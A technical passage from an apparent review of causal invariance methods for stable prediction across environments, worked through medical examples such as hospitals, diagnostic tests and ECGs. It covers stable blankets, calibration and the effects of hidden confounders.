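Enforcing marginal invariance can also reduce accuracy when the label's frequency differs between environments. Suppose that 10% of patients at one clinic and 50% at another have the disease. If φ(X) has the same distribution at both, any yes-or-no rule based on it flags the same share r of patients at each clinic. Its error rate is at least |r − 0.1| at the first clinic and |r − 0.5| at the second, and these bounds add up to at least 0.4. The average error rate across the two clinics is therefore at least 20%, even if the original photographs contain enough information to diagnose every patient correctly.

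### Features with the same distribution given the label

Label-conditional invariance requires φ(X) to have the same distribution in every environment among cases with the same label, so φ(X) is independent of E given Y. Two common measures of a medical test also condition on the label. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative.

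Even if both are constant, a positive result can mean different things at sites with a different frequency of the disease, or prevalence, as with the breast masses at Duke and Emory. For example, at a screening clinic where 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity gives 90 true positives and 90 false ones. A patient who tests positive there has a 50% chance of having the disease, which is called the test's positive predictive value. At a specialist hospital where 500 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, the same test gives 450 true positives and 50 false ones, so its positive predictive value is 90%.

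If the prevalence doesn't change, label-conditional invariance is enough to make Y independent of E given X, because by Bayes' rule P(Y|X) depends only on P(Y) and P(X|Y). Together, these assumptions are strong, because they make the whole joint distribution of X and Y the same in every environment. P(Y|X) can also be invariant when they don't hold. In the earlier example of hospitals that lose different shares of their blood samples, the distribution of X₂ given Y differs between hospitals, but the distribution of Y given X₂ is the same.

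Wang and Veitch show that when only the label frequencies change, a predictor's expected loss in the new environment is its average training loss, with each case weighted by the ratio of its label's new frequency to its training frequency. In the example above, a model fitted at the screening clinic predicts a 50% chance of disease after a positive result and 1.2% after a negative one. At the specialist hospital, patients with the disease count five times as much and healthy patients 5/9 as much. The average log loss rises from 0.26 to 0.83 bits, while a model refitted at the hospital would have a loss of 0.47 bits. Wang and Veitch believe that label frequencies usually change only to a limited extent, so such predictors often remain nearly optimal. That is more plausible for two similar hospitals than for a move from screening to specialist care.

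Sensitivity and specificity may not be constant either. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) analyses a graph in which the objects photographed vary between environments, even within a class. In that graph, the features that determine the label satisfy neither marginal nor label-conditional invariance. The same can happen in medicine if heart attacks tend to be more severe at one hospital than another, because severe attacks release more enzymes and are easier to detect. Van Amsterdam (2024) notes in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that systematic reviews of diagnostic models have found sensitivity and specificity varying with prevalence, which is known as the spectrum effect.

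### Equal error in every environment

Another common aim is for a predictor to have the same average loss, or risk, in every environment. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) lists training methods, including one that penalises the variance of the risk across environments.

An invariant rule can have very different risks in different environments. Suppose patients with mild artery narrowing have a 5% chance of a heart attack and patients with severe narrowing have a 50% chance, at every hospital. Severe narrowing affects 10% of patients at the first hospital and 60% at the second. The best yes-or-no prediction is wrong for 5% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones, so the overall error rate is 9.5% at the first hospital and 32% at the second. The log loss doubles from 0.36 to 0.71 bits. Both are higher at the second hospital because more of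 its patients have severe narrowing, which makes their outcome harder to predict, and no rule based on narrowing alone can reduce them. Equalising the risks would therefore require making the predictions worse at the first hospital.

Equal risk doesn't imply invariance either. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals have a disease. One hospital's test detects every case but gives a false positive for 20% of healthy patients. The other hospital's test has no false positives but misses 20% of cases. A doctor who trusts the test is wrong 10% of the time at both hospitals, but a positive result means an 83% chance of disease at the first and a 100% chance at the second.

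*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) separates instability from difficulty by comparing two predictors that use the same inputs. One comes from the old environment, and the other is the best possible predictor for the new one. Both do worse if the new cases are harder, so only the gap between them measures how much performance is lost by using an outdated rule. The gap is zero in the artery example and 0.36 bits for the test that moves from the screening clinic to the specialist hospital.

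Some researchers call predictions stable if their error is stable, which is a different requirement from invariance. In *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases*, Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues (2020) study data in which a confounder such as age affects the features and has a changing association with the label. They show that if the confounder's influence is removed only from the training data, a linear predictor's mean squared error still depends on the covariance between the confounder and the label in the new data. Correcting the features in the new data as well removes this dependence, but the error still changes with the variance of the label.

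### Invariance of the conditional mean

Some methods require only that the average label given the features, E[Y|X_S], is the same in every environment. (Here E means expectation, not environment.) Full invariance implies this weaker condition, as *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes in deriving its training objective. For a label that is either 0 or 1, the two conditions are equivalent, because the average label is the probability that Y = 1. *Mining Invariance from Nonlinear Multi-Environment Data* (Goddard, Du and Xiang, 2024) relies on this equivalence for binary classification, and contrasts full invariance with the weaker form used in stabilized regression, the method of Pfister and colleagues.

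For a numerical label, the conditional average can be the same in every environment even when the conditional distribution isn't. In the linear example, the muscle damage Y equals X₁ plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at one hospital and 2 at another, perhaps because the second treats patients less consistently. The average of Y given x₁ is x₁ at both hospitals, so the same rule gives the smallest squared error at both. However, the chance that the damage exceeds this prediction by more than 2 units is 2.3% at the first hospital and 15.9% at the second. A doctor can therefore use one rule at both hospitals for a best estimate of the damage, but not for the probability that the damage is severe.

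Invariant risk minimization requires only that the same classifier, applied to the representation, is the best one in every environment.

### Calibration in every environment

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, of all the patients to whom it gives a 90% chance of illness, 90% should be ill. Wald and colleagues show that checking calibration separately in each environment is a way to check for invariance.

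They give the example of a classifier that outputs 0.9 for a group of patients in each of two hospitals, when 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other. If both hospitals contribute equally many such patients, exactly 90% of the pooled group are ill, so the classifier appears calibrated. The pooled predictor in the linear example has the same fault. Its predictions are right on average across the training hospitals, but too high by c/(2 + v) in a hospital whose analyser adds c more than the average.

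Wald and colleagues call a classifier f invariant if the average label among cases with the same output is the same in every training environment. Their main lemma connects this to calibration in two steps:

- If f is calibrated in every environment, the average label among cases with output α is α in all of them, so f is invariant.
- If f is invariant, let g(α) be the average label that all environments share at output α. Replacing every output α with g(α) makes the classifier calibrated in every environment. It also cannot increase the mean squared error in any of them, since the average is the prediction with the smallest squared error.

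Invariance given the predictor's output is weaker than invariance given the features. Patients with different features can have the same output, and differences between environments may cancel among them. A classifier that always predicts the overall frequency of the disease is also calibrated in every environment if that frequency is the same in all of them. Calibration therefore has to be combined with some measure of accuracy.

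Calibration in the training environments also doesn't by itself guarantee calibration in new ones. Wald and colleagues prove that it does for a linear classifier when the features are normally distributed given the label and the label is equally common everywhere. If the number of training environments is more than twice the number of unstable features, a classifier that is calibrated in all of them must give every unstable feature a weight of zero, except in coincidental combinations of environments that have probability zero. With 10 unstable features, this requires at least 21 hospitals. A second theorem, for linear regression, allows the distribution of the label's causes to change too. Both theorems assume that there are no hidden variables and no arrow from the environment to the label. For a neural network trained on images, they are at most a reason to try calibrating across environments,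 since the network isn't linear and the number of unstable features is unknown.

### Whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features

Which quantities stay the same between environments depends on the direction of causation. Prediction is causal when the features cause the label. This is often true of prognosis, as when a doctor uses age and cholesterol to predict a future heart attack. Prediction is anti-causal when the label causes the features, which is often true of diagnosis. For example, a heart attack that is already happening causes the chest pain and the electrocardiogram (ECG) changes that a doctor uses to diagnose it.

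Van Amsterdam applies this distinction to case-mix, the kinds of patients a clinic sees. If clinics differ only in how common the causes are, the graph is E → X → Y for prognosis and E → Y → X for diagnosis. By d-separation, P(Y|X) is invariant in the first graph and P(X|Y) is invariant in the second. The table compares the earlier examples of artery narrowing and the test with 90% sensitivity.

| | First site | Second site |
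|---|---|---|
| **Prognosis from artery narrowing** | | |
| Patients with severe narrowing | 10% | 60% |
| Severe narrowing among patients who have an attack | 53% | 94% |
| Mild narrowing among patients who don't | 94% | 56% |
| Chance of an attack given severe narrowing | 50% | 50% |
| **Diagnosis from a test** | | |
| Patients with the disease | 10% | 50% |
| Positive result among patients with the disease | 90% | 90% |
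| Negative result among patients without it | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of disease given a positive result | 50% | 90% |

Calibration depends on P(Y|X), so a well-calibrated prognostic model should remain calibrated when the case-mix changes. Discrimination, the ability to separate patients with and without the disease, depends on P(X|Y), so it should remain stable in a diagnostic model. If both properties are stable across several clinics, the clinics probably differ little, so this is weaker evidence of robustness than if only one is stable. Neither is guaranteed to be stable if the environment also acts on the effect, as when laboratories use different analysers.

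Van Amsterdam tested part of this theory on 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular prediction models from a registry. The measure of discrimination was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. The relative change in AUC between the original study and later validations had about 8 times as much variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This agrees with the theory, but only 16 validations were of diagnostic models, and the registry had no numerical data on calibration.

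The direction of causation also determines which condition to impose during training. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch et al., 2021) considers an attribute Z that should not influence a prediction, such as the sentiment of a product review when the task is to predict the product's category. Ideally, the prediction would be the same if only Z had been different. Nobody can observe this directly, so the paper derives conditions that such a predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. If the label Y causes the text, the prediction must be independent of Z given Y. If the text causes the label and a common cause links Z and Y, the prediction must be independent of Z without conditioning on Y, which is generally incompatible with the first condition.

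They tested this on Amazon reviews by training language models with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. Predicting whether readers found a review helpful is a causal task, since readers judge the text. Predicting whether the product is clothing is anti-causal, since the product affects what people write. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, and it improved accuracy when the association between sentiment and label changed. On the anti-causal task, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than using no penalty. Both labels were equally common in these tests, which avoids the prevalence problem.

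Wang and Veitch extend the analysis to problems where the nuisance attribute is unknown but the environments are recorded. They assume that a hidden common cause links the attribute to the label and varies between environments. A representation unaffected by the attribute then satisfies a different condition in each of three cases:

- For retinal photographs, where the disease causes the features, φ(X) is independent of E given Y.
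- For the helpfulness of reviews across product types, where the text causes the label, φ(X) is independent of E.
- For medical records that contain both causes and effects of a disease, with the nuisance attribute affecting the effects, Y is independent of E given φ(X).

Only the last of these is the kind of invariance that a stable prediction requires. In the retinal case, stable predictions also require that the disease be equally common everywhere or that the predictions be corrected for its new frequency. In the reviews case, without further assumptions, there may be no fixed predictor that is right in every environment. Each condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a representation may satisfy it and still depend on the nuisance attribute.

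Even within anti-causal problems, the right inputs depend on details of the graph. Blaas and colleagues consider diagnosing a heart condition Y from an ECG X when the age distribution of patients changes between environments. Age affects both the condition and the ECG. Conditioning on age blocks every path from the environment to the label, so P(Y | X, age) is invariant, but P(Y | X) generally is not. In one simulation, a high reading indicated disease in one patient group and a low reading indicated it in the other. A predictor that ignored the group did worse than chance when the second group made up more than 80% of patients instead of the original 40%. Including the group as an input removed the drop in performance caused by the shift. But if a covariate is associated with the disease only through a common cause, and that association changes, including the covariate can make a predictor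 less robust.

Their results on real data were less dramatic. They trained a network on a public collection of 21,837 ECGs and raised the share of patients over 74 in the test set from 25% to as much as 90%. Adding age to the inputs improved performance only slightly and inconsistently, and did not reduce the area under the ROC curve. They suggest that the disease may affect the ECG much more strongly than age affects the disease, in which case leaving age out would barely affect performance.

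More recent papers still differ on which condition to require. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) proposes a general graph for anti-causal prediction and requires the prediction to be independent of all unwanted variables given the label. It proves that such a prediction reflects only the direct effect of the label on the input. This requirement conflicts with the advice of Blaas and colleagues if age affects both the disease and the ECG and the modeller considers age's influence unwanted. *DISCO*'s condition makes the predictor equally good at detecting the disease at every age, while following Blaas and colleagues makes its probabilities correct at every age. Because the disease is more common in older patients, Bayes' rule implies that a predictor can't have both properties unless it is never wrong.

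## Which sets of features give stable predictions when every variable is observed

Anyone who knows the causal graph can find invariant sets without looking at any data. A set S of features is invariant if it d-separates the environment E from the label Y.

This test requires that the graph is correct, that the data include every common cause of any two variables in the graph, and that there is no arrow from E to Y. Pfister and colleagues also assume that nothing in the graph affects the environment.

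The premise about the arrow from E to Y matters because features can block a path only at a node between its two ends, and the path E → Y has no such node. It therefore stays open whichever features we choose. Suppose hospitals in the linear example also differ in how quickly they treat patients, which adds d to the muscle damage, so Y := X₁ + d + N_Y. The best prediction from X₁ is then x₁ + d, and the best prediction with no features is d. Adding the enzyme reading X₂, which the hospital's analyser shifts by c, gives (x₁ + x₂ + d − c)/2. This rule is the same everywhere only if d − c is the same in every hospital, a coincidence that faithfulness rules out.

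Better records can sometimes remove the problem. If the hospital affects the damage only through the delay before treatment, and the delay is one of the features, the direct arrow becomes a chain, E → delay → Y, which conditioning on the delay blocks.

Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, call a set that passes the graphical test "intervention stable". Every such set is invariant, but an invariant set can fail the test. They conjecture that such exceptions have probability zero when the model's parameters are drawn from a continuous distribution. But some exceptions have an ordinary explanation, as in the example of the hospitals that lose different shares of their blood samples.

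### The parents of the label

Under these premises, the parents of the label Y always form an invariant set, because Y := f_Y(parents, N_Y). Once we fix the parents, only the noise N_Y can vary, and its distribution is the same in every environment.

The graph gives the same answer. On any path from E to Y, let V be the last node before Y. V is not E, because E has no arrow into Y.

- If the last edge is V → Y, then V is a parent. It is in the set and sends out an arrow along the path, so it blocks the path.
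- If the last edge is V ← Y, the path leaves both of its ends along outgoing arrows. Two arrowheads must therefore meet somewhere between them, at a collider. The collider nearest to Y is a descendant of Y. Neither it nor any of its descendants can be a parent of Y, since the graph would then contain a cycle. The set therefore contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants, and the path is blocked there.

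This argument requires the complete set of the label's parents. It also assumes that no hidden variable causes both the label and one of its parents, since such a variable can break the guarantee.

Kühne and colleagues point out that predicting from the label's parents has a further advantage when the label is a function of those parents plus independent noise. The mean squared error of the best such predictor is then the variance of the noise, however the environment changes the parents. Without this additive form, the error can change with the mix of patients, as in the earlier example of artery narrowing.

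The label's parents can be weak predictors, though. A doctor diagnosing a heart attack would not want to rely on artery narrowing and ignore every symptom. Some effects of the label are also safe to use, and the graph shows which ones.

### Eight sets of features in a linear example

Pfister and colleagues extend their linear example, in which Y := X₁ + N_Y and X₂ := Y + c + N₂, with a second effect of the label. Let it be a scan, X₃ := Y + N₃, that every hospital performs in the same way. X₁ and the noise terms again have variance 1. (The equation for X₃ printed in the paper also contains the shift, but the paper's conclusion that X₃ is safe to use requires leaving it out.)

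The mean squared error for each of the eight subsets is 1 divided by its total precision, where precision is 1 divided by a variance. Without X₁, the variance of Y is 2, so the total starts at 1/2. Knowing X₁ reduces the variance to 1, so the total starts at 1. Each of the two effects adds 1 to the total if the subset includes it. For example, the error for X₃ alone is 1/(1/2 + 1) = 2/3.

If a predictor fitted in a hospital with c = 0 uses X₂, its weight on X₂ and its error there happen to be the same number, m. In a hospital with shift c, every prediction is off by a further mc, so the error becomes m + m²c².

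| Features used | Invariant | Error in a hospital with shift c | Error at c = 0 | Error at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| X₁ | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₃ | Yes | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| X₁, X₃ | Yes | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X₂ | No | 2/3 + 4c²/9 | 0.67 | 4.67 |
| X₁, X₂ | No | 1/2 + c²/4 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| X₂, X₃ | No | 2/5 + 4c²/25 | 0.40 | 1.84 |
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | No | 1/3 + c²/9 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

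The invariant sets are exactly the four without X₂, since conditioning on X₁ or X₃ does not open the path through X₂. A feature can therefore give stable predictions without being a cause of the label. The scan predicts the damage better than the cause of the damage does, with an error of 2/3 compared with 1.

The best invariant set is X₁ with X₃. Using all three features is more accurate than using this set in the original hospital, but less accurate once |c| exceeds about 1.22.

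As in the example with two features, the pooled predictor relies less on X₂ when the training hospitals are more varied. If their shifts have mean 0 and variance v, least squares gives

prediction = [(1 + v)(x₁ + x₃) + x₂] / (3 + 2v)

With v = 4, the weight on X₂ is 1/11, and the pooled predictor is more accurate than the best predictor from X₁ and X₃ when |c| is below about 3.1.

### The Markov blanket and the stable blanket

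Within a single environment, the best set of features for predicting the label Y is its Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that makes all the others irrelevant to Y. In a fully observed graph without cycles, the blanket consists of Y's parents, its children and its children's other parents. These other parents belong in the blanket because a child is a collider between them and Y. If another illness also raises the enzyme reading, for example, knowing whether a patient has that illness helps a doctor interpret a high reading.

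In the linear example, the Markov blanket contains all three features. It has the lowest error at c = 0, but it isn't invariant because it includes X₂. The same problem arises whenever Y has an intervened child, meaning a child with an arrow from E. The Markov blanket includes every child, so conditioning on it opens the path from E to Y through that child.

Pfister and colleagues introduced the stable blanket to keep as much of the Markov blanket as possible. First remove the intervened children of Y and all of their descendants, then take the Markov blanket of Y among the remaining features. Let D be the set of removed features, and let K be the children of Y that are not in D. Then

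SB(Y) = PA(Y) ∪ K ∪ (PA(K) \ {Y})

where PA means "parents of" and the last term removes Y itself from the parents of K. In words, the stable blanket contains the parents of Y, the children of Y that are neither intervened nor downstream of an intervened child, and the other parents of those children. In the linear example, D contains only X₂ and K contains only X₃, so the stable blanket is {X₁, X₃}.

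The proof for the parents extends to this set. It already covers paths that reach Y through a parent, so we only need to consider paths that reach Y through a child V.

- If V is in D, the collider nearest to Y is V or a descendant of V. It and all its descendants are also in D, so none of them is in the stable blanket, and the path is blocked.
- If V is in K, it is in the stable blanket. It blocks the path unless it is a collider. If it is a collider, the node before it on the path is another parent of V. This node cannot be E, because V is not an intervened child. It is therefore in the stable blanket too, and it blocks the path because it sends out an arrow along it.

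The stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket if the environment acts on no child of Y, and only the parents of Y if it acts on every child. Most graphs fall between these two cases. An example in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) has six features in the Markov blanket and four in the stable blanket.

### Constructing a stable blanket

Kühne and colleagues illustrate the construction with a graph of five features. In the linear version that they use for simulations, the assignments are:

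- X₂ := N₂
- X₁ := 1.1X₂ + 0.3N₁ + a shift set by the environment
- Y := X₁ + 0.8X₂ + 0.4N_Y
- X₃ := 1.2Y + 0.5N₃
- X₄ := 1.4Y + 0.55X₂ + 0.2N₄ + a shift set by the environment
- X₅ := 1.3X₄ + 0.2N₅

The noise terms have variance 1. The environment therefore has arrows into X₁ and X₄. The stable blanket follows in four steps:

1. The children of Y are X₃ and X₄. The environment acts on X₄ but not on X₃, so X₄ is the only intervened child.
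2. X₅ is a descendant of X₄, so D = {X₄, X₅}.
3. The parents of Y are X₁ and X₂, and both stay in.
4. The remaining child is X₃. Its only parent is Y, so it brings in no other features.

The stable blanket is {X₁, X₂, X₃}. It includes X₁, even though the environment acts on it, because only X₁ can block the chain E → X₁ → Y. Gamella and Heinze-Deml prove that an intervened parent belongs to every set that passes the test.

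X₂ is also necessary, because conditioning on the collider X₁ opens the path E → X₁ ← X₂ → Y, which only X₂ can then block. If an environment adds s to X₁, the best intercept for a predictor based on X₁ alone changes by −0.68s. Predictions that use one parent without the other are therefore unstable here. Of the 32 possible sets of features, only {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₂, X₃} pass the test.

The assignments also show the drawbacks of each choice. Suppose researchers fit predictors in an environment without shifts and use them in another environment that adds a constant δ to X₄.

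| Features used | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Parents: X₁, X₂ | 0.160 |
| Stable blanket: X₁, X₂, X₃ | 0.083 |
| Stable blanket and X₅ | 0.023 + 0.26δ² |
| Markov blanket: X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄ | 0.016 + 0.33δ² |

The stable blanket has about half the error of the parents, and neither error depends on δ. The Markov blanket has far lower error when δ is 0, because X₄ measures Y very precisely. A shift of only 0.45 in X₄, whose standard deviation is about 3.3, cancels this advantage. The row with X₅ drops X₄ but still has most of the instability, because X₅ passes on the shift in X₄. This is why the construction also removes the descendants of intervened children.

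A new environment may also change which variables a mechanism depends on. In the example by Kühne and colleagues, people who react to a predictor can make X₄ depend on X₁ and X₃ as well, which adds two arrows to the graph. The stable blanket stays the same because the new arrows point into X₄, which is already in D. Kühne and colleagues prove that the blanket stays the same for any new arrows into variables the environment acts on, provided the arrows create no cycle and do not start at Y or at a feature in D.

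That last condition can fail. Suppose the scan result, X₃, also depends on the dose of contrast agent, W, which each hospital sets in its own way. The stable blanket then includes both X₃ and W. If a new hospital chooses the dose after seeing the enzyme reading, X₂, it adds the arrow X₂ → W. The dose and the scan result are now descendants of X₂, an intervened child, so the old stable blanket no longer guarantees stable predictions. A modeller therefore has to know which mechanisms can change and what information will be available to whoever changes them.

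### Features that are safe only in combination

The other parents in the stable blanket can make an unsafe feature safe. Suppose that the enzyme reading rises with the age of the test's reagents, W, and that hospitals' laboratories differ only in how long they keep them. The laboratory records W with every test. Leaving the scan aside, the assignments for the test become:

- W := c + N_W
- X₂ := Y + W + N₂

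The path is now E → W → X₂ ← Y. Conditioning on X₂ alone opens the path, as before. Conditioning on W as well blocks it again, because W is the middle of a chain. Therefore {X₂, W} is invariant, but {X₂} is not.

If N_W also has variance 1, the best predictor from X₁ and X₂ in a hospital with c = 0 is (2x₁ + x₂)/3. In a hospital with a different c, this predictor's error is 2/3 + c²/9. Adding W gives the predictor (x₁ + x₂ − w)/2, which has an error of 1/2 in every hospital. W, the age of the reagents, is by itself independent of the muscle damage, so researchers who kept only the features that correlate with the label would discard it, even though including it makes predictions from the enzyme reading stable.

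Whether a child of the label counts as intervened therefore depends partly on which variables are recorded. If the laboratory doesn't record W, the graph of the recorded variables has a direct arrow from E to X₂, so the stable blanket excludes the enzyme reading.

The example also shows that invariance can disappear and return as features are added to a set. The empty set is invariant, adding X₂ destroys invariance, and then adding W restores it. The same pattern appears in an example by Gamella and Heinze-Deml, whose list of stable sets includes {X₀} and {X₀, X₃, X₄} but not {X₀, X₃}.

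Even combining two invariant sets can produce an unstable one, as Pfister and colleagues note. To see how, suppose that every hospital now measures the enzyme in the same way, but that poor kidney function, U, also raises the reading. A second blood test, A, measures kidney function, and its calibration varies between hospitals. With B for the enzyme reading, the path is

E → A ← U → B ← Y

A and B are both colliders on this path. If a predictor uses only one of them, the path stays blocked at the other, but using both opens it. A predictor with both readings uses the kidney test to estimate how much of a high enzyme reading comes from the kidneys, and that estimate is wrong if the kidney test's calibration has changed. Adding a direct record of U would block the path again.

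Some stable sets contain a feature that is in the Markov blanket but outside the stable blanket, although Pfister and colleagues remark that none can. The remark is true of the intervened children and their descendants, but not of those children's other parents. For example, if another illness V affects an intervened child X₂ and nothing else, V is in the Markov blanket but outside the stable blanket. The set {V} still passes the test, because leaving out X₂ keeps the path E → X₂ ← Y blocked.

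Adding a feature to an invariant set, or removing one from it, can thus make the set no longer invariant. A search that adds or drops one feature at a time may stop too early, while an exhaustive search has to test more than a million sets when there are 20 features. If the graph is known, researchers can read the stable blanket directly from it. They can then fit a predictor to the pooled data from all their environments, because the rule they are estimating is the same in each.

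### The best predictor without the unstable features

Pfister and colleagues proved that the stable blanket has the lowest average squared error among invariant sets. Kühne and colleagues proved a stronger result about predictors that use no feature in D, the set of intervened children and their descendants. In every environment, the best predictor based on the stable blanket has an expected loss no higher than that of any function of the features outside D. The features used by that function need not form an invariant set. The result holds for squared error, for log loss with a yes-or-no label, and for any other loss that is lowest on average when the prediction equals the true mean.

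The proof has three steps. Let A be the set of all features outside D.

1. A is itself an invariant set, by the same argument about paths as for the stable blanket. The average of Y given all the features in A is therefore the same function in every environment.
2. The stable blanket is the Markov blanket of Y within A, so the other features in A add nothing once we know it. The average of Y given A equals the average of Y given the stable blanket.
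3. In any environment, the best prediction from the features in A is the average of Y given A. By the second step, this is the stable blanket's prediction, so no other function of those features can do better.

The parents of Y are in A, so they cannot predict Y better than the stable blanket in the same environment. Under faithfulness, no other invariant set can either, because a set that contains a feature from D leaves a path open and so is not invariant.

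The result doesn't cover predictors that use features in D. The predictor with all three features in the linear example is one of these, and it is more accurate when the shift is small.

The stable blanket's error can still vary between environments. In a nonlinear simulation by Kühne and colleagues, X₃ is tanh(1.2Y) + 0.45Y² plus noise. This curve is flat near Y = −0.7, so X₃ gives little information about labels there. The stable blanket's error rose when the environment moved Y towards values at which X₃ is less informative. About 80% of the rise came from this loss of information, and the rest came from errors in estimating the rule.

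The comparison also assumes that both predictors face the same environment. If people react to a predictor, a different predictor may lead them to choose a different environment. Kühne and colleagues construct an example with a yes-or-no label and two environments. The label is "yes" with probability 1/2 in the first environment and 1/3 in the second. X₁ records the environment and is the label's only parent. X₂ is an effect of the label that equals 0 in the first environment and matches the label in the second.

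The parent-based predictor, which uses X₁, has a mean squared error of 1/4 in the first environment and 2/9 in the second. The predictor based on the stable blanket, {X₁, X₂}, has errors of 1/4 and 0. Suppose that whoever chooses the environment wants to minimize the average squared prediction. With the parent-based predictor, this average is 1/4 in the first environment and 1/9 in the second, so they choose the second and the error is 2/9. With the stable blanket, it is 1/4 in the first and 1/3 in the second, so they choose the first and the error is 1/4. The stable blanket predicts at least as well in both environments, but its error is larger here because it leads them to choose a different environment.

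Kühne and colleagues prove that this reversal cannot happen for two common kinds of reaction. In one, people try to maximize the predictor's error. In the other, they want a higher or lower average prediction and weigh it against a cost that does not depend on the predictor, like drivers who want a lower premium but have to pay for safety features. In each environment, the average prediction from any invariant set equals the average label, so these drivers would make the same choice whether the predictor used the stable blanket or the parents. The stable blanket is also at least as accurate as the parents in any one environment.

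## Hidden common causes and the use of part of an unstable feature

The results about parents and stable blankets assume that the data include every common cause of any two variables in the graph. Medical records rarely meet this condition. A hidden common cause can make a feature a collider even if the label has no effect on that feature, and it can also leave no invariant set.

### Features that collide without being effects of the label

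In the lung cancer example from Subbaswamy and colleagues, a tool diagnoses the disease (Y) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking (H) causes cancer. It also causes heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. The records don't show who smokes, and prescribing policies differ between hospitals. The graph is

E → A ← H → Y, with A → C ← Y

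Aspirin use is a collider on the path from the hospital to the label, although cancer does not affect who takes aspirin. Conditioning on aspirin use (A) opens the path, and so does conditioning on chest pain (C), because chest pain is a descendant of aspirin use. Conditioning on smoking would block the path, but nobody recorded smoking, so predictors cannot use it. The empty set is therefore the only invariant set.

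Taking aspirin is evidence of smoking, and therefore of cancer, in a hospital that gives aspirin mainly to smokers, but not in one that prescribes it regardless of whether patients smoke.

A linear version shows the size of the effect. Let Y be the size of a tumour and A the dose of aspirin:

- H := N_H
- Y := H + N_Y
- A := bH + N_A
- C := Y − A + N_C

The noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Only b, which measures how strongly the dose depends on smoking, differs between hospitals. Without any features, the mean squared error is 2. In a hospital with b = 1, the best predictor from both features is 0.8A + 0.6C, with an error of 0.6. If another hospital uses this rule, its error is

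0.56 + 0.04(2 − b)²

This is 0.72 if the hospital ignores smoking (b = 0). It is 1.2 if the hospital gives smokers much less aspirin than other patients (b = −2), perhaps because its doctors worry about stomach ulcers.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, describe a chest X-ray problem with the same structure. The label is pneumonia, and the features are the X-ray and its style, such as its orientation, its colouring and any text on it. The hidden common cause is the hospital department. Departments differ in how many of their patients have pneumonia, and in the equipment and protocols that affect the style. A model can learn which styles come from departments with many pneumonia patients, but its predictions then become unreliable when a department changes its equipment. Leaving out the style as a separate feature doesn't help, because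 the style also affects the image, just as aspirin affects chest pain.

If the records included the common cause, smoking, the set {H, A, C} would be invariant, with an error of 1/2 in every hospital. A substitute for smoking would be less useful. If the records instead included carbon monoxide in the breath, F := H + N_F, measured the same way in every hospital, F alone would be an invariant set, with an error of 1.5. A feature that shares a hidden cause with the label is therefore not always unstable. But F is only a noisy effect of smoking, so conditioning on it doesn't block the path through smoking, and adding aspirin or chest pain to F would make the set unstable.

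Sometimes the missing variable lies between a feature and the label. *A Universal Hierarchy* discusses a model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital tended to send them directly to intensive care. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, before patients had received any such care, so it would have rated patients with asthma as low-risk when they were not. The admission policy affects deaths through intensive care. If the records don't show who received intensive care, the policy has the same effect as an arrow from the environment to the label, and no set of features is invariant. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that a predictor that included intensive care as an input would be stable if the admission policy changed.

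### Two-headed arrows

Hidden variables can make a graph large, and none of them can be in a set of features. Xiang therefore works with the graph's latent projection, which contains only the recorded variables and the environment. Two rules determine its edges:

- An arrow goes from one variable to another if the full graph has a directed path between them on which every intermediate node is hidden.
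- A two-headed arrow connects two variables if a hidden common cause affects both, either directly or through other hidden variables.

The aspirin graph becomes

E → A ↔ Y, with A → C ← Y

The rules for blocking a path stay the same, except that a two-headed arrow counts as having an arrowhead at each end. Two arrowheads meet at A on the path E → A ↔ Y, so A is a collider. This version of the rules, called m-separation, gives the same results for recorded variables as d-separation in the full graph.

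The parents of the label no longer always form an invariant set. Kühne and colleagues give an example with two branches:

E → X₁ → X₂ ↔ Y and X₂ → X₃ → Y

X₃ is the only parent of Y, and conditioning on it blocks the chain that runs through it. However, X₃ is also a descendant of the collider X₂, so conditioning on it opens the path E → X₁ → X₂ ↔ Y, and {X₃} is not invariant. Conditioning on X₁ as well blocks this path, so {X₁, X₃} is invariant.

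In some graphs, no set works. The smallest example is

E → X₁ → Y, with X₁ ↔ Y

Suppose that X₁ is the dose of a sedative, Y is how drowsy the patient becomes, and the hidden cause H is the severity of the illness. Sicker patients are drowsier and also receive higher doses. Hospitals differ by an amount c in the dose they give:

- X₁ := c + H + N₁
- Y := X₁ + H + N_Y

If we leave out the dose, the chain E → X₁ → Y is open, and the best prediction is c. If we include it, the path E → X₁ ↔ Y opens, and the best prediction is 1.5x₁ − c/2. Both predictions depend on the hospital. A high dose may mean that the patient is very ill or that the hospital gives everybody high doses, and we can't tell which from the dose alone.

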